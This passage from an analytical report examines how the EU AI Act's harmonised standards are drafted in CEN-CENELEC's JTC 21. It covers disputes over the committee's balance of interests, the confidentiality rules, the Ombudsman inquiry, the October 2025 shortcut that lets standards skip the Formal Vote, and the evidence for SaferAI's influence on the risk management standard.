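Under these procedures, a drafter can matter more than a voter, because others have to argue for changes to the drafter's text. If the first draft requires providers to set their limits on risk before testing, opponents have to build agreement to remove that requirement; otherwise, the safety group has to build agreement to add it. Drafters also choose the definitions, which matter a great deal. One of Gornet's interviewees estimated that 80% of the work is establishing what the experts are talking about, and that the technical requirements are much easier afterwards.

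Another interviewee, who runs a small company, said that persistence could offset size. The balance of power with the large firms changed once the company had mastered its subject and others saw that it was "holding the reins". A safety nonprofit could do the same in risk management, and SaferAI's Gealy was well placed to try as co-project leader. But a project leader has to produce a text that others will accept, and one who consistently favours a single camp will not reach consensus.

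The thesis also gives reasons to doubt that small organisations often manage this. Experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find time and money and are often frustrated by the process. Personal networks matter too. One interviewee had brought about fifteen people into CEN-CENELEC. Another said openly that recruiting like-minded colleagues gave their side more weight in negotiations, and a large company can presumably recruit from its own staff.

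Not everyone in the committee thinks more civil society members would improve the result. One interviewee complained that these groups know less about the technology and defend their interests strongly, which slows agreement. That criticism applies less to a safety nonprofit that sends an engineer. Gornet anonymised the interviewees, and the published distribution of their backgrounds does not link any of them to SaferAI or AI Standards Lab. Although the interviews are good evidence of how the committee works, they are therefore only indirect evidence of how safety groups fared in it.

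### The dispute over balance

Who dominates the committee is disputed. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that later complained to the Ombudsman, published its own count of JTC 21's members. It identified 143 people, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55%, while civil society accounted for 9%, or about 13 people. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM, at least three from Google and two from Amazon.

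In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* of 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of participants. It called this a functional feature of technical standards and pointed out that the full list of registered members had more than 200 names. It also said that there were clearly more experts from societal organisations than in standards work for other safety laws.

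A year later, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different account. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's Inclusiveness task group had launched on 14 March 2025, which asked experts about their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. The Commission said the results "show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents represent more than half" of JTC 21's experts. The detailed results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, and in its reply the Commission gave neither the number of respondents nor a separate figure for civil society.

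Gornet also classified the 218 people registered with Working Group 4 by hand, taking their names from the internal membership list and looking up their current employers. Three in four members came from the private sector, and transnational companies alone accounted for almost a third. But "private" here includes everyone outside government and universities, so a consumer association is counted in the same category as Google. Only 12 members, about 5.5%, came through partner organisations, such as those for consumers and workers, that do not belong to a national body.

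| Count | People covered | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory, January 2025 | 143 identified members of JTC 21 | Sorted by the interest they represent | 55% companies and consultancies, 16% academia, 9% civil society |
| Inclusiveness task group, March 2025 | Experts who answered; number not public | Questionnaire | Over half from civil society, public authorities, academia or "independents" |
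| Gornet, thesis of 2025 | 218 people registered with Working Group 4 | Internal list matched by hand with public information | Three in four private, including nonprofits |

Corporate Europe Observatory's 9% covers civil society alone, while the Commission's "more than half" also includes three other groups. A public authority may want strict standards, but its priorities may be quite different from a nonprofit's. It is fairer to compare the Commission's figure with the 45% of members (65 people) whom Corporate Europe Observatory placed outside companies and consultancies.

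The word "independents" could explain that small gap, so the two results may describe much the same committee. Many consultants work alone, and a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick "independent" on a questionnaire while a campaign group counts the same person as a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants in the January count had done so, the non-corporate group would have grown from 65 to 72 of the 143, just over half. This assumes that the other 65 all fit the Commission's categories. If some were staff of standards bodies, more than seven consultants would have had to tick "independent" for the group to reach that share.

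Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members, but the registered list had more than 200. Its percentages would be wrong if people from well-known companies were easier to identify. The questionnaire reached people through a group devoted to inclusiveness, so those who care about the subject may have been more likely to reply. Without a public response rate, outsiders can't tell how much this skewed the result. Gornet's list is the most complete, but it covers only one working group, whose subject especially attracts civil society.

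The January count is the most useful of the three for estimating how many nonprofit experts sat in JTC 21, because it reports civil society separately. A plausible estimate is around one in ten members. The Commission's figure is better evidence that large companies did not make up most of the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's numbers also support this, since only 54 of the 143 members it counted represented companies of any size.

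None of these numbers measures influence. Gornet's list includes people who follow the work without contributing, and a company with four experts in four delegations has more chances to shape national positions than one with all four in the same delegation. For votes, the makeup of the national committees arguably matters more. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests held 56% of the seats in the French committee, 58% in the Dutch and 50% in the British. To get a Dutch vote for a stricter text, someone like Koen Holtman of AI Standards Lab, who appears to have entered through the Netherlands, would have had to persuade some of the companies.

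Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the European Commission to introduce rules on balance like those for the expert groups that advise it on policy. The Commission replied that those rules would require experts to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict-of-interest rule, but a weaker answer to the request for balance, since a committee could admit AI companies and still limit their share of the seats.

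The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November with the decision *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finding no maladministration and noting that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. The Ombudsman assessed the Commission's conduct and did not rule on whether JTC 21 was balanced.

### The Inclusiveness task group

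JTC 21's main internal answer to this criticism is the Inclusiveness task group, which it created in January 2023 on the initiative of ETUC and SBS. A representative of ETUC has chaired the group from the start, and one from ANEC later joined as co-chair. Small-business and civil society representatives attend its monthly meetings, along with a few people from industry and the Commission.

CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* sets out the group's aim that all interested parties should be able to participate effectively and that the committee should properly consider their contributions. The group pursues this aim through modest measures. It publishes the newsletter, plans webinars and workshops, and proposes indicators that working groups can use to judge their own progress. The newsletter had just over 100 subscribers in 2024 and about 500 by the time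 the Commission replied to the Ombudsman.

The group has probably made it easier for newcomers to follow the work. It can recommend changes, but it has no power to reserve seats for nonprofits, reopen a rejected comment or delay a vote. After the 2025 questionnaire, it proposed several measures to improve participation and posted them with the results on the internal platform, where an outside organisation considering whether to join could not read them.

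### The October 2025 shortcut

The acceleration measures of October 2025 allow an AI Act standard to skip the Formal Vote after a positive Enquiry and allow comments from the Enquiry to be left for the next version. This can remove a nonprofit's last opportunity to change a draft.

Losing the Formal Vote matters less to nonprofits than losing the revision that comes before it, since the vote allows only a yes or a no and nonprofits do not cast one. Under the normal rules, a persuasive comment could improve a draft that most countries already supported. Under the shortcut, the same comment changes the published text only if enough countries reject the draft. A nonprofit would therefore have to persuade national bodies to reject an entire standard over a flaw that might have been easy to fix during revision.

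The shortcut also makes an approving vote harder to interpret. National bodies often support a draft on the understanding that the committee will fix the problems they have listed. If the committee publishes the draft unrevised, a country that wants changes has to decide whether those changes are important enough to vote against it.

CEN-CENELEC called the measure "exceptional and temporary" and justified it by the urgent demand for standards, which its technical boards wanted available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards said they had consulted the Annex III organisations, that the Enquiry would stay open to everyone and that JTC 21 would start work on the next version immediately after publication.

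There is a reasonable case for publishing an imperfect standard and then revising it. Without a standard, providers that have to comply will each choose their own method. For a safety group, an imperfect standard in use could be better than a stricter one that arrives after companies have built their procedures. But the argument depends on the next version arriving soon. CEN normally reviews a standard within five years of publication, according to SBS, and the promise to start revising immediately had no completion date. Companies that have paid to implement the first version will also have a reason to resist changes to it.

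With the shortcut, nonprofits in a delegation or with liaison status had their last good opportunity to change the text earlier, in the working group's discussion before the Enquiry. Outside groups could not see the draft then, and by the time the public consultation opened, their comments might affect only a later edition. The shortcut therefore increased the advantage of organisations already inside, such as SaferAI, and made everyone else's comments less valuable.

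The committee can skip the approval vote but does not have to, and the quality management standard still went to one. Because the committee might skip the vote for the standards still in development, a nonprofit has good reason to treat the Enquiry draft as the final text and raise its objections earlier.

The pressure for speed is also likely to outlast these standards. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules that would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal includes clearer deadlines and wider participation for smaller firms.

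If a weak clause survives all these stages and the Commission cites the standard, only a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection under EU law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A nonprofit that lost the argument in the committee would have to persuade a government or members of Parliament to pursue an objection, while companies continued to benefit from the presumption of conformity.

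## What did the confidentiality rules prevent?

Before the Enquiry, an expert from a safety nonprofit was not supposed to show a draft clause to anyone outside the standards system or reveal which colleague had opposed it. The nonprofit could still publish its own proposals, describe its own role and argue for a principle in public, but it could not easily prove that a draft fell short of that principle.

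### The rules

The main rule on documents is section 10.5 of CEN-CENELEC's Internal Regulations Part 2. As the European Commission quoted it to the Ombudsman, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating in" the two organisations' work. The wording is broad enough to cover drafts, comments and meeting papers. (The Commission used the January 2025 edition; CEN's *Reference documents* lists a 2026 edition as current.)

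ETUC treats section 10.5 as a requirement. A notice in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) says that all ongoing projects are "subject to confidentiality requirements" and refers readers to their national body for details. An expert could argue that the section is only advice, because it uses "should", which marks a recommendation in CEN and CENELEC's drafting conventions, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

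Under a code of conduct that participants hear at the start of each meeting, experts may not reveal another participant's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that is not in the official minutes. This resembles the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The exception for official minutes is of little use to outsiders, because the minutes are not public.

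Contributors also assign the exploitation rights in their text to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell the standards. Contributors may keep using their own text "provided that such exploitation does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work".

Suppose SaferAI's expert submits two pages on how to set limits on risk. SaferAI could probably publish those pages as an article or expand them into a research paper. It would have a weaker case for submitting most of a standard and then posting the same text as a free guide, since companies might use the guide instead of buying the standard. Once colleagues have rewritten the two pages, the new version also contains their work, so SaferAI can no longer treat all of it as its own contribution. This is an inference from the copyright rule, which leaves much room for argument about what harms sales.

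Experts can also talk about themselves and, in general terms, about progress. EU law requires CEN and CENELEC to publish their work programme, so the existence and subject of a draft are public. CEN's *Availability on information sites of documents and other communications* (2013) advises keeping more detailed planning information within the technical committee and its groups. ETUC's newsletter nevertheless reports delays, the number of comments on a draft and the removal of the risk catalogue, without printing draft clauses.

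### What this meant for a small nonprofit

The effects on safety groups are mostly inferred from the rules rather than documented. The clearest is that the rules limited outside review. If an engineer at SaferAI wanted a university statistician to check a clause on estimating the probability of harm, the engineer could not email the draft. Instead, the statistician could join a national mirror committee, or the engineer could describe the problem without sharing the text.

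SaferAI would do better to publish its own proposed method, invite criticism and then submit the improved version. But the outside reviewers could not follow what the working group did with the text afterwards. The people who wrote risk catalogue entries for Koen Holtman's project could not follow what it did with their entries either.

The same rules apply to large companies but probably restrict them less. A company with experts in four national delegations can have four specialists read a draft, whereas a nonprofit with one expert has to look for help elsewhere. It is unclear whether an expert may show a draft to colleagues at the same employer. Section 10.5 refers to cooperating "bodies", which clearly includes AFNOR and DIN but may not include every organisation whose staff they nominate.

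The confidentiality rules made campaigning even harder. Before the Enquiry, a nonprofit could say publicly that providers should set their limits on risk before testing a system, but it could not quote a draft that lacked this requirement or name the company that had argued against it. A journalist or member of the European Parliament would have had only the nonprofit's word that there was a problem.

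The Commission's account of the rules mentions no penalty for breaching section 10.5. But the national body that nominated an expert could presumably withdraw the nomination, and an expert known for leaking would struggle to build consensus. CEN-CENELEC's *What is Copyright?* is more explicit, warning that copying even part of a standard or other publication without permission breaks the law and can lead to legal penalties.

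Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigned from outside, could criticise the committee's membership and procedures but had no drafts to analyse. This may help explain why the public dispute over JTC 21 has been largely about who sits on it and much less about what the standards require.

The rules also made it hard for funders to check what a nonprofit had achieved. SaferAI could tell a donor that James Gealy was co-project leader of the risk management standard. But it could not share two successive drafts to show what had changed, or the record of how the group had answered its comments, without breaking section 10.5, which makes no exception for donors. When the Enquiry opened, the donor could read the clauses but could not see who had written them. The same secrecy would make an exaggerated claim hard to disprove, so donors have reason to be cautious about any participant's account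 of its own influence.

### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

The strongest legal argument for opening up the drafting process comes from a case about access to toy standards. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that ruling. The judges held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested.

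Michael Veale of University College London told Euronews that the Commission now has to give free access to such standards on request (Fortuna, *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding*). CEN and CENELEC replied that the standards remain under copyright, which may limit what people can do with a copy. On that view, a nonprofit could read a cited standard for free but might need permission to post an annotated version online.

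Veale also pointed out that the ruling did not change the drafting process. Experts were still writing the AI Act standards "behind closed doors", even if people could later read them for free.

### The Ombudsman case

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to extend the court's reasoning from finished standards to the process of writing them. On 12 May 2025 it sent the Commission a paper by an external lawyer, which argued that standardisation must follow the EU's rule-of-law principles. The same day it requested the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the risk management standard.

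It complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025, before the Commission had answered that request. In the complaint, it called for minutes and working documents to be published as well as affiliations, and for a better balance of interests on the committee.

The Commission answered the access request on 28 August. Its digital department, DG CONNECT, said that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. However, the European Commission later explained that five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act have access to JTC 21's folders on the standards bodies' platform, and CEN (2026) reported that the Commission has permanent access to its draft standards. EU access law may not treat a file that officials can open on someone else's platform as a document the Commission holds. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked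 for a review of the answer but did not, so this legal question remained untested.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she explained why secrecy might matter more here than in ordinary technical work. The drafters would have to make not only technical choices but also "broader discretionary choices" about how much protection people should have. Following a harmonised standard might also be the only practical way for companies to show compliance.

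Anjinho questioned the Commission's earlier claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In its 2016 judgment in *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice had required the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". She sent 13 questions and asked to inspect several sets of documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

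The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted its duty to monitor the process but maintained that drafting was the responsibility of private organisations with their own rules. An uncited standard gives no presumption of conformity, so on the Commission's reading a draft is not yet part of EU law and the 2024 judgment does not apply to it. The Commission said the same of experts' contributions, agendas and minutes. It also argued that the general law on access to EU documents requires it to protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It concluded that releasing preparatory material would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially and that it therefore had to refuse.

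The distinction between a draft and a cited standard correctly reflects the court's decision, but it does not settle whether the public has other strong reasons to see drafts or minutes. For example, people may want to object to a rule before it takes effect, and a right to read the finished text comes too late for that. The claim of commercial harm is also more convincing for a nearly finished draft, which a company might use instead of buying the standard, than for an agenda or a list of participants.

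In a letter of 30 April 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the judges had taken no position on whether an overriding public interest might require the release of agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked to meet Commission staff before 16 June to discuss how they would handle requests for such documents and whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies.

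The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November. She said the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and had meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means available to it to make the standards bodies more open, and issued "a series of suggestions" for doing so.

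The case summary does not list those suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman published a news release headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission could most obviously act on that request through the conditions it attaches to standardisation requests and grants, though this is an inference and may not be what Anjinho proposed.

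The decision changed nothing immediately for the nonprofits in JTC 21. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow a suggestion, and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC because they are private organisations. By then the quality management standard was on sale and the Enquiry on risk management had opened, so greater openness would mainly help with the remaining drafts and later editions.

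### The case for secrecy

The standards bodies have a financial reason to control access. Sales of standards partly fund their work, as Olia Kanevskaia of Utrecht University told Fortuna. Veale said that the full set of standards a law refers to can cost hundreds of euros. If anyone could read a nearly final draft for free, some buyers might use it instead of buying the standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model before requiring disclosure of drafts or membership. Orgalim, a federation of European technology industries, also wants any solution on access to standards to be "financially viable".

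This is a serious argument about the text of standards, especially because the national bodies also organise much of the drafting, but it does little to justify secrecy about membership. A list of experts and their employers is no substitute for a standard, and publishing it would cost very little. The Commission had also cited personal data protection as a reason not to share minutes or names. That concern is legitimate, but the committee could address it by naming only organisations, not individuals.

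Confidentiality may also improve negotiations. A company's engineer might admit that the company's testing method misses certain failures, or accept a compromise that its public relations staff would dislike. This can help safety nonprofits too, because they need companies to explain how their systems fail. But the code of conduct already protects such exchanges by preventing attribution, and the committee could keep that rule while publishing minutes that record the arguments without names.

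The Commission also argued that JTC 21 needs people from industry, both for their technical knowledge and because companies are the main users of the standards. If openness drove these people away, the standards might be less practical. But publishing affiliations would exclude no one, unlike the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commission objected to. A few companies might still prefer not to reveal which standards they were working on.

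The Commission has since moved towards disclosure. Its October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation regulation would require standards organisations to publish a list of all interested parties that take part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), an analysis by ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation for open technologies. Eight months earlier, the Commission had told the Ombudsman that the standards bodies' structure and procedures were internal matters.

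The proposal would also write the 2024 judgment into legislation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that dedicated repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), written for the open-source think tank OpenForum Europe, lists access to harmonised standards among the problems that led to the revision. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so it is unlikely to open up the drafting of the current AI Act standards.

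### What the public can see, and what it costs

Outsiders can first read a complete draft at the Enquiry stage. Drafts have no single European price because national bodies distribute and sell them in their own countries. Some of these bodies, including DIN and BSI, let people read drafts for free on an online comment portal while the consultation is open, and charge for a copy to keep. Cost is therefore a smaller obstacle at this stage than timing, given the October 2025 shortcut.

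The consultation opens only the text. The table combines the rules with the Commission's position in the Ombudsman case.

| Material | Who can see it during drafting | When the public can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft standard | Participating bodies and the Commission | From the Enquiry, through a national body |
| Final standard | Participating bodies and the Commission | For a fee on publication; free on request to the Commission after citation |
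| Experts' comments and the group's responses | Participating bodies | No scheduled release |
| Agendas and minutes | Participating bodies | No scheduled release |
| List of experts | Participants, who see each expert's national body but not employer | No scheduled release |
| An expert's own role and proposals | Anyone the expert tells | At any time, if publication does not harm sales of the standard |

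Once the Enquiry on the risk management draft began, SaferAI could ask an outside researcher to read the clauses and could publicly criticise them by number. Copyright still prevented it from reposting the whole document, but short quotations were easier to justify because EU copyright law lets member states permit quotation for criticism or review once a work is lawfully available to the public. A confidential working draft would not have met that condition.

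## What was SaferAI's part in writing the risk management standard?

James Gealy of SaferAI helped lead the drafting of prEN 18228, the standard on risk management. Public sources do not give his start date in the role, and accounts of the drafting do not credit him or SaferAI with any particular clause. The draft treats risk as harm to people rather than as a threat to a company's goals. That approach suits a safety group, but the AI Act had already largely settled it.

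### From checklist to Enquiry draft

JTC 21 first planned a checklist for managing AI risks. It later replaced the checklist with a full standard, according to an internal dashboard that ETUC reproduced in September 2024. DIN's project record lists 9 April 2024 as the start date and Working Group 2 as the group responsible.

The dashboard lists Renaud di Francesco as the editor. He also chaired the Working Group 2 task group responsible for the text. By September 2024 the working group had set up three smaller groups to study terminology, risk acceptability and the fit with existing risk management frameworks. JTC 21 had also declined to develop the standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of what ETUC called the specificities of the European context.

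Di Francesco, who led the task group, died suddenly at the end of 2024, as JTC 21 was preparing to send the Commission a preliminary draft. JTC 21 sent the draft in February 2025.

ETUC did not name a successor. StandICT.eu lists two of its German fellows, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, as "convenor" in connection with the standard, but gives no dates and does not name the group. They may have led the task group after di Francesco. Emilia Tantar and Ansgar Koene convened Working Group 2 itself in 2024, according to slides by Danish Standards.

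ETUC reported that the "Project Editors", whom it did not name, presented the standard's structure to invited civil society groups at an online workshop on 22 April 2025. The plural suggests that at least two people were sharing the job by then.

The committee draft went to an internal ballot in June 2025, and the working group began resolving the comments in September. ETUC reported that by November the group had dealt with the disputed comments on the definitions and the requirements for the risk management system, and had moved on to the clause on the risk management process. The group finished the draft in December and sent it to the Commission, although a revised scope had not yet been approved. The Enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, the day BSI made the British version available for comment (*BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, 2026).

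The risk management draft was eight to eleven months late by the timeline ETUC expected in April 2025, with drafts entering public consultation (the Enquiry) one after another over the summer. It was well over a year late by the plan in Danish Standards' 2024 slides, which was to publish the standards themselves in early 2025, after the Enquiry.

Di Francesco's death probably slowed the work, but it can't explain most of the delay. A different working group wrote the cybersecurity draft, which was due for Enquiry in July 2025 and also opened on 7 May 2026. The quality management draft came from Working Group 2, like the risk management draft, and drew almost as many comments. The group agreed on that text on 14 October 2025, and the Enquiry opened about two weeks later. The risk management draft waited more than four months after the group had finished it, during the Commission's review and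 the approval of the new scope.

### What a project leader could decide

The AI Standards Hub calls Gealy co-project leader in an undated profile, while Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast episode of 20 May 2026, describes him as co-editing the standard. The two titles probably refer to one role, since ETUC's newsletters use "editor" and "project leader" for people who appear to do much the same job.

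The August 2024 dashboard lists only di Francesco, and the podcast page lists Gealy as co-leader by May 2026. Gealy may well have stepped in after di Francesco's death and been one of the editors at the April 2025 workshop. But based on the dated evidence alone, he could also have become co-leader after the group finished the draft in December 2025. The timing affects how much influence he could have had as co-leader, because the group had settled the main disputes over definitions and requirements by November 2025.

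An editor's power comes mostly from preparing the text and proposing responses to comments. According to ETUC, after the Enquiry on the quality management standard, the project editor proposed a response to each of the 1,288 comments, and the group set aside five days in London to discuss requests for reconsideration.

Suppose an expert comments that a provider should have to record why it judged a risk acceptable. The editor can write a sentence requiring this, and it goes into the draft unless someone asks for reconsideration. If a company's expert objects and persuades the group, the editor may have to write a sentence they dislike.

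The more than 1,300 comments on the risk management draft led to more than 400 such requests. If each request concerned a different comment, about 30% of the proposed answers were contested and the rest stood. That would have given the editors considerable influence over wording that nobody chose to dispute, though some of those comments would have been about spelling or numbering.

The group still made the broader choices. A slide presentation published by the Council of the EU says that participants "collectively agree on the content of the standards". The project leaders could not set the scope alone or send the text to Enquiry without the group's agreement. Gealy also shared the role with at least one other person, so a sentence from the editors was not necessarily his.

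### Risk to the organisation or harm to people

The most important design choice was whose risk the standard should manage. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an organisation that follows it starts from its own goals, which may include profit, reputation or legal compliance.

ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this approach to AI. It helps organisations that develop or use AI manage the associated risks and is meant for use alongside ISO 31000, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026). JTC 21 adopted ISO/IEC 23894 as a European standard before writing its own text on AI risk.

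Product-safety standards focus on the people a product could hurt. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write about safety, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, defines it the same way. Neither definition of harm includes a manufacturer's possible losses.

A hypothetical hiring program illustrates the difference. Suppose it ranks 10,000 applicants a year and, because of a fault, wrongly rejects 200 qualified people with disabilities. Few of them learn why. The provider expects one lawsuit every five years, costing €100,000, or an average of €20,000 a year. Repairing the fault would cost €300,000.

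Under the product-safety approach, the provider has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm to applicants is, reduce it, and then decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. A provider that looked only at its own finances might instead buy insurance, or write a contract that makes the employer liable. Either measure would reduce the risk to the provider, but the program would still reject the same 200 people.

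ISO 31000 lets an organisation choose its own objectives, and a law meant to protect job applicants can't depend on whether a software company has decided to protect them. There is still a reasonable case for the standard, because an organisation can make protecting other people one of its objectives, and a company that already uses ISO 31000 for its financial and security risks would avoid running a second system.

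The Joint Research Centre argued for focusing on people in its 2024 brief. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, had already used the methods of established safety sectors as their model. In those sectors, a manufacturer rates each hazard for likelihood and severity, places it on a grid, and uses a policy set in advance to decide which risks need further reduction. Pouget and Zuhdi found that ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 require users to document consequences and set criteria for acceptable risk, but give little useful guidance on how to do so.

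They also saw a problem with the product-safety model. It was developed around physical injury, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights, and the EU's charter contains fifty of these rights. Courts usually decide how serious a violation is and what could justify it. Engineers can rate the severity of a broken arm fairly easily, but they have no settled scale for unfair treatment by a hiring program.

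Public sources do not name the experts who defended ISO 31000 inside JTC 21. The creation of a group on existing frameworks suggests that some members wanted a close connection to ISO 31000. Pouget and Zuhdi report that some standards organisations advised the EU against using its traditional product-safety framework for AI if the requirements involved "subjective testing" and required a high degree of legal certainty. Their objection was to the Act's whole approach, and it did not necessarily imply support for ISO 31000.

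The product-safety side won, and the Enquiry draft, part of which iTeh Standards publishes as a sample, is based on "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management". The draft describes risk as the probability and severity of harm, and excludes risks to organisations from its scope. It takes its definition of a "risk management file" from ISO 14971 and adapts its definition of risk management from ISO/IEC Guide 63, which is written for medical device standards. It covers ISO 31000 only in an informative annex, which imposes no requirements.

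The exclusion of organisational risk may have come late. In February 2026, while the revised scope was awaiting approval, ETUC described a standard that covered potential effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The scope published in May refers only to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. ETUC was probably describing the old scope, in which case the revision removed society at large as well as organisations and markets. A group worried about large-scale dangers from AI might regret that. The introduction still covers damage to the environment and critical infrastructure where it could affect people's health, safety or rights.

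The AI Act limited how much the dispute could affect the outcome. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A standard built on a company's own objectives would have had little chance of passing the Commission's review. Members who preferred ISO 31000 could argue about terminology and compatibility, but they could not change the legal definition of risk.

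### What SaferAI and others say about its contribution

SaferAI describes its aims broadly in public. A profile on Holistic AI's tracker describes its founder, Siméon Campos, as focused on "developing AI risk management standards, particularly for large language models". That goes beyond JTC 21's task, since the European standard covers AI systems in general, including hiring programs that may use a language model or a much simpler method. Gealy works more directly on language models at ISO and IEC.

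The podcast page connects Gealy's interest in risk and quality management to his spacecraft work and to the lessons of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch. That background would probably make him comfortable with the product-safety approach, although the page does not record which side he took in the committee.

According to these sources, SaferAI's people had a role in writing the standard. The sources contain no claim that SaferAI introduced a particular requirement or defeated a weaker proposal. The confidentiality rules may be the reason, but they would still have allowed SaferAI to publish its own proposals.

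Adam Leon Smith, one of the podcast's hosts, edited the quality management standard in the same working group, so he was well placed to know whether Gealy was co-editing the risk management standard. The podcast page is therefore useful confirmation of Gealy's role, even if Gealy supplied the biography, as guests commonly do. It is much weaker evidence of Gealy's influence on the text.

Other nonprofits have described their contributions in more detail. ETUC assembled a task force on 13 June 2025 to review the risk management and quality management drafts, and sent Working Group 2 consolidated comments, according to its account in CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. It wanted the standards to reflect workers' needs, but did not list the changes it requested or obtained. Equinet, the network of equality bodies, submitted documents on human oversight in connection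 with risk management and trustworthiness. ANEC, the consumer organisation, asked the committee to consider every stage of a product's life, and Working Group 2 discussed its contributions.

ETUC reported in its newsletter that SaferAI attended the Copenhagen plenary, but it did not describe what SaferAI had contributed to the draft. This is only weak evidence that SaferAI did little, because the newsletter's editors work most closely with ETUC and ANEC and know more about those groups' submissions. SBS, whose expert chaired Working Group 2, does not assess SaferAI in its public guide to drafting.

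Industry participants do not directly confirm this either. Gornet's interviews ended in October 2024, when di Francesco was still leading the project, so they could not have covered what Gealy did as co-leader after di Francesco's death.

### A test for crediting influence

A fair test of SaferAI's influence on a feature of the standard would look for four kinds of evidence:

- **A documented role:** someone from SaferAI was in a position to shape the feature before the group settled it.
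- **Its own claim:** SaferAI says publicly that it proposed or defended the feature.
- **Confirmation by others:** a person with access to the drafting, and preferably with different interests, supports that account.
- **An earlier position:** SaferAI argued for the feature in public before the draft appeared.

Confirmation by others is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, especially if it comes from someone who opposed the proposal. A role in the drafting shows only that SaferAI had the opportunity to influence the standard, and many other people may have shared its earlier position. Even with all four, the feature might have been included anyway because of the law or an existing standard.

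The table applies the test to three features that are visible in the published part of the draft.

| Evidence | Risk as harm to people | Provider sets criteria for acceptable risk | Management over the whole life cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's role | Gealy co-led the project; start date unknown | Same | Same |
| SaferAI's own claim | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Confirmation by others | None documented | None documented | None for SaferAI; ETUC reports contributions by ANEC |
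| Closest earlier position | Pouget and Zuhdi, March 2024 | Pouget and Zuhdi, March 2024 | ANEC, reported in February 2025 |

The definition of risk is the weakest evidence of SaferAI's influence on the standard. It came from the Act, the Commission's research centre supported it, and medical device makers had used it for years. Gealy may have helped defend it against colleagues who preferred the one in ISO 31000, but the result would probably have been the same without him.

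The case that SaferAI contributed is stronger for the criteria for acceptable risk. Article 9 requires that the risk left after precautions be judged acceptable, but it does not explain how a provider should judge this. The draft has a detailed section on setting the criteria and an annex on the evidence for them. This is close to SaferAI's specialism, and according to SCAI, it was already publishing its ratings of AI developers by April 2025.

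However, di Francesco was already leading the group on risk acceptability in September 2024, and ISO 14971 offered a model that any expert in medical devices would have known. Crediting SaferAI with this part of the text would require evidence that Gealy was co-leader before the group settled it in autumn 2025, or that a distinctive SaferAI proposal reappears in the draft.

In the same section, the standard requires providers to set objective criteria but does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Pouget and Zuhdi had reported in 2024 that experts at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. ANEC and European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, had argued that such decisions belonged in the democratic process. If nonprofits influenced this omission, the best-documented influence was in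 favour of it.

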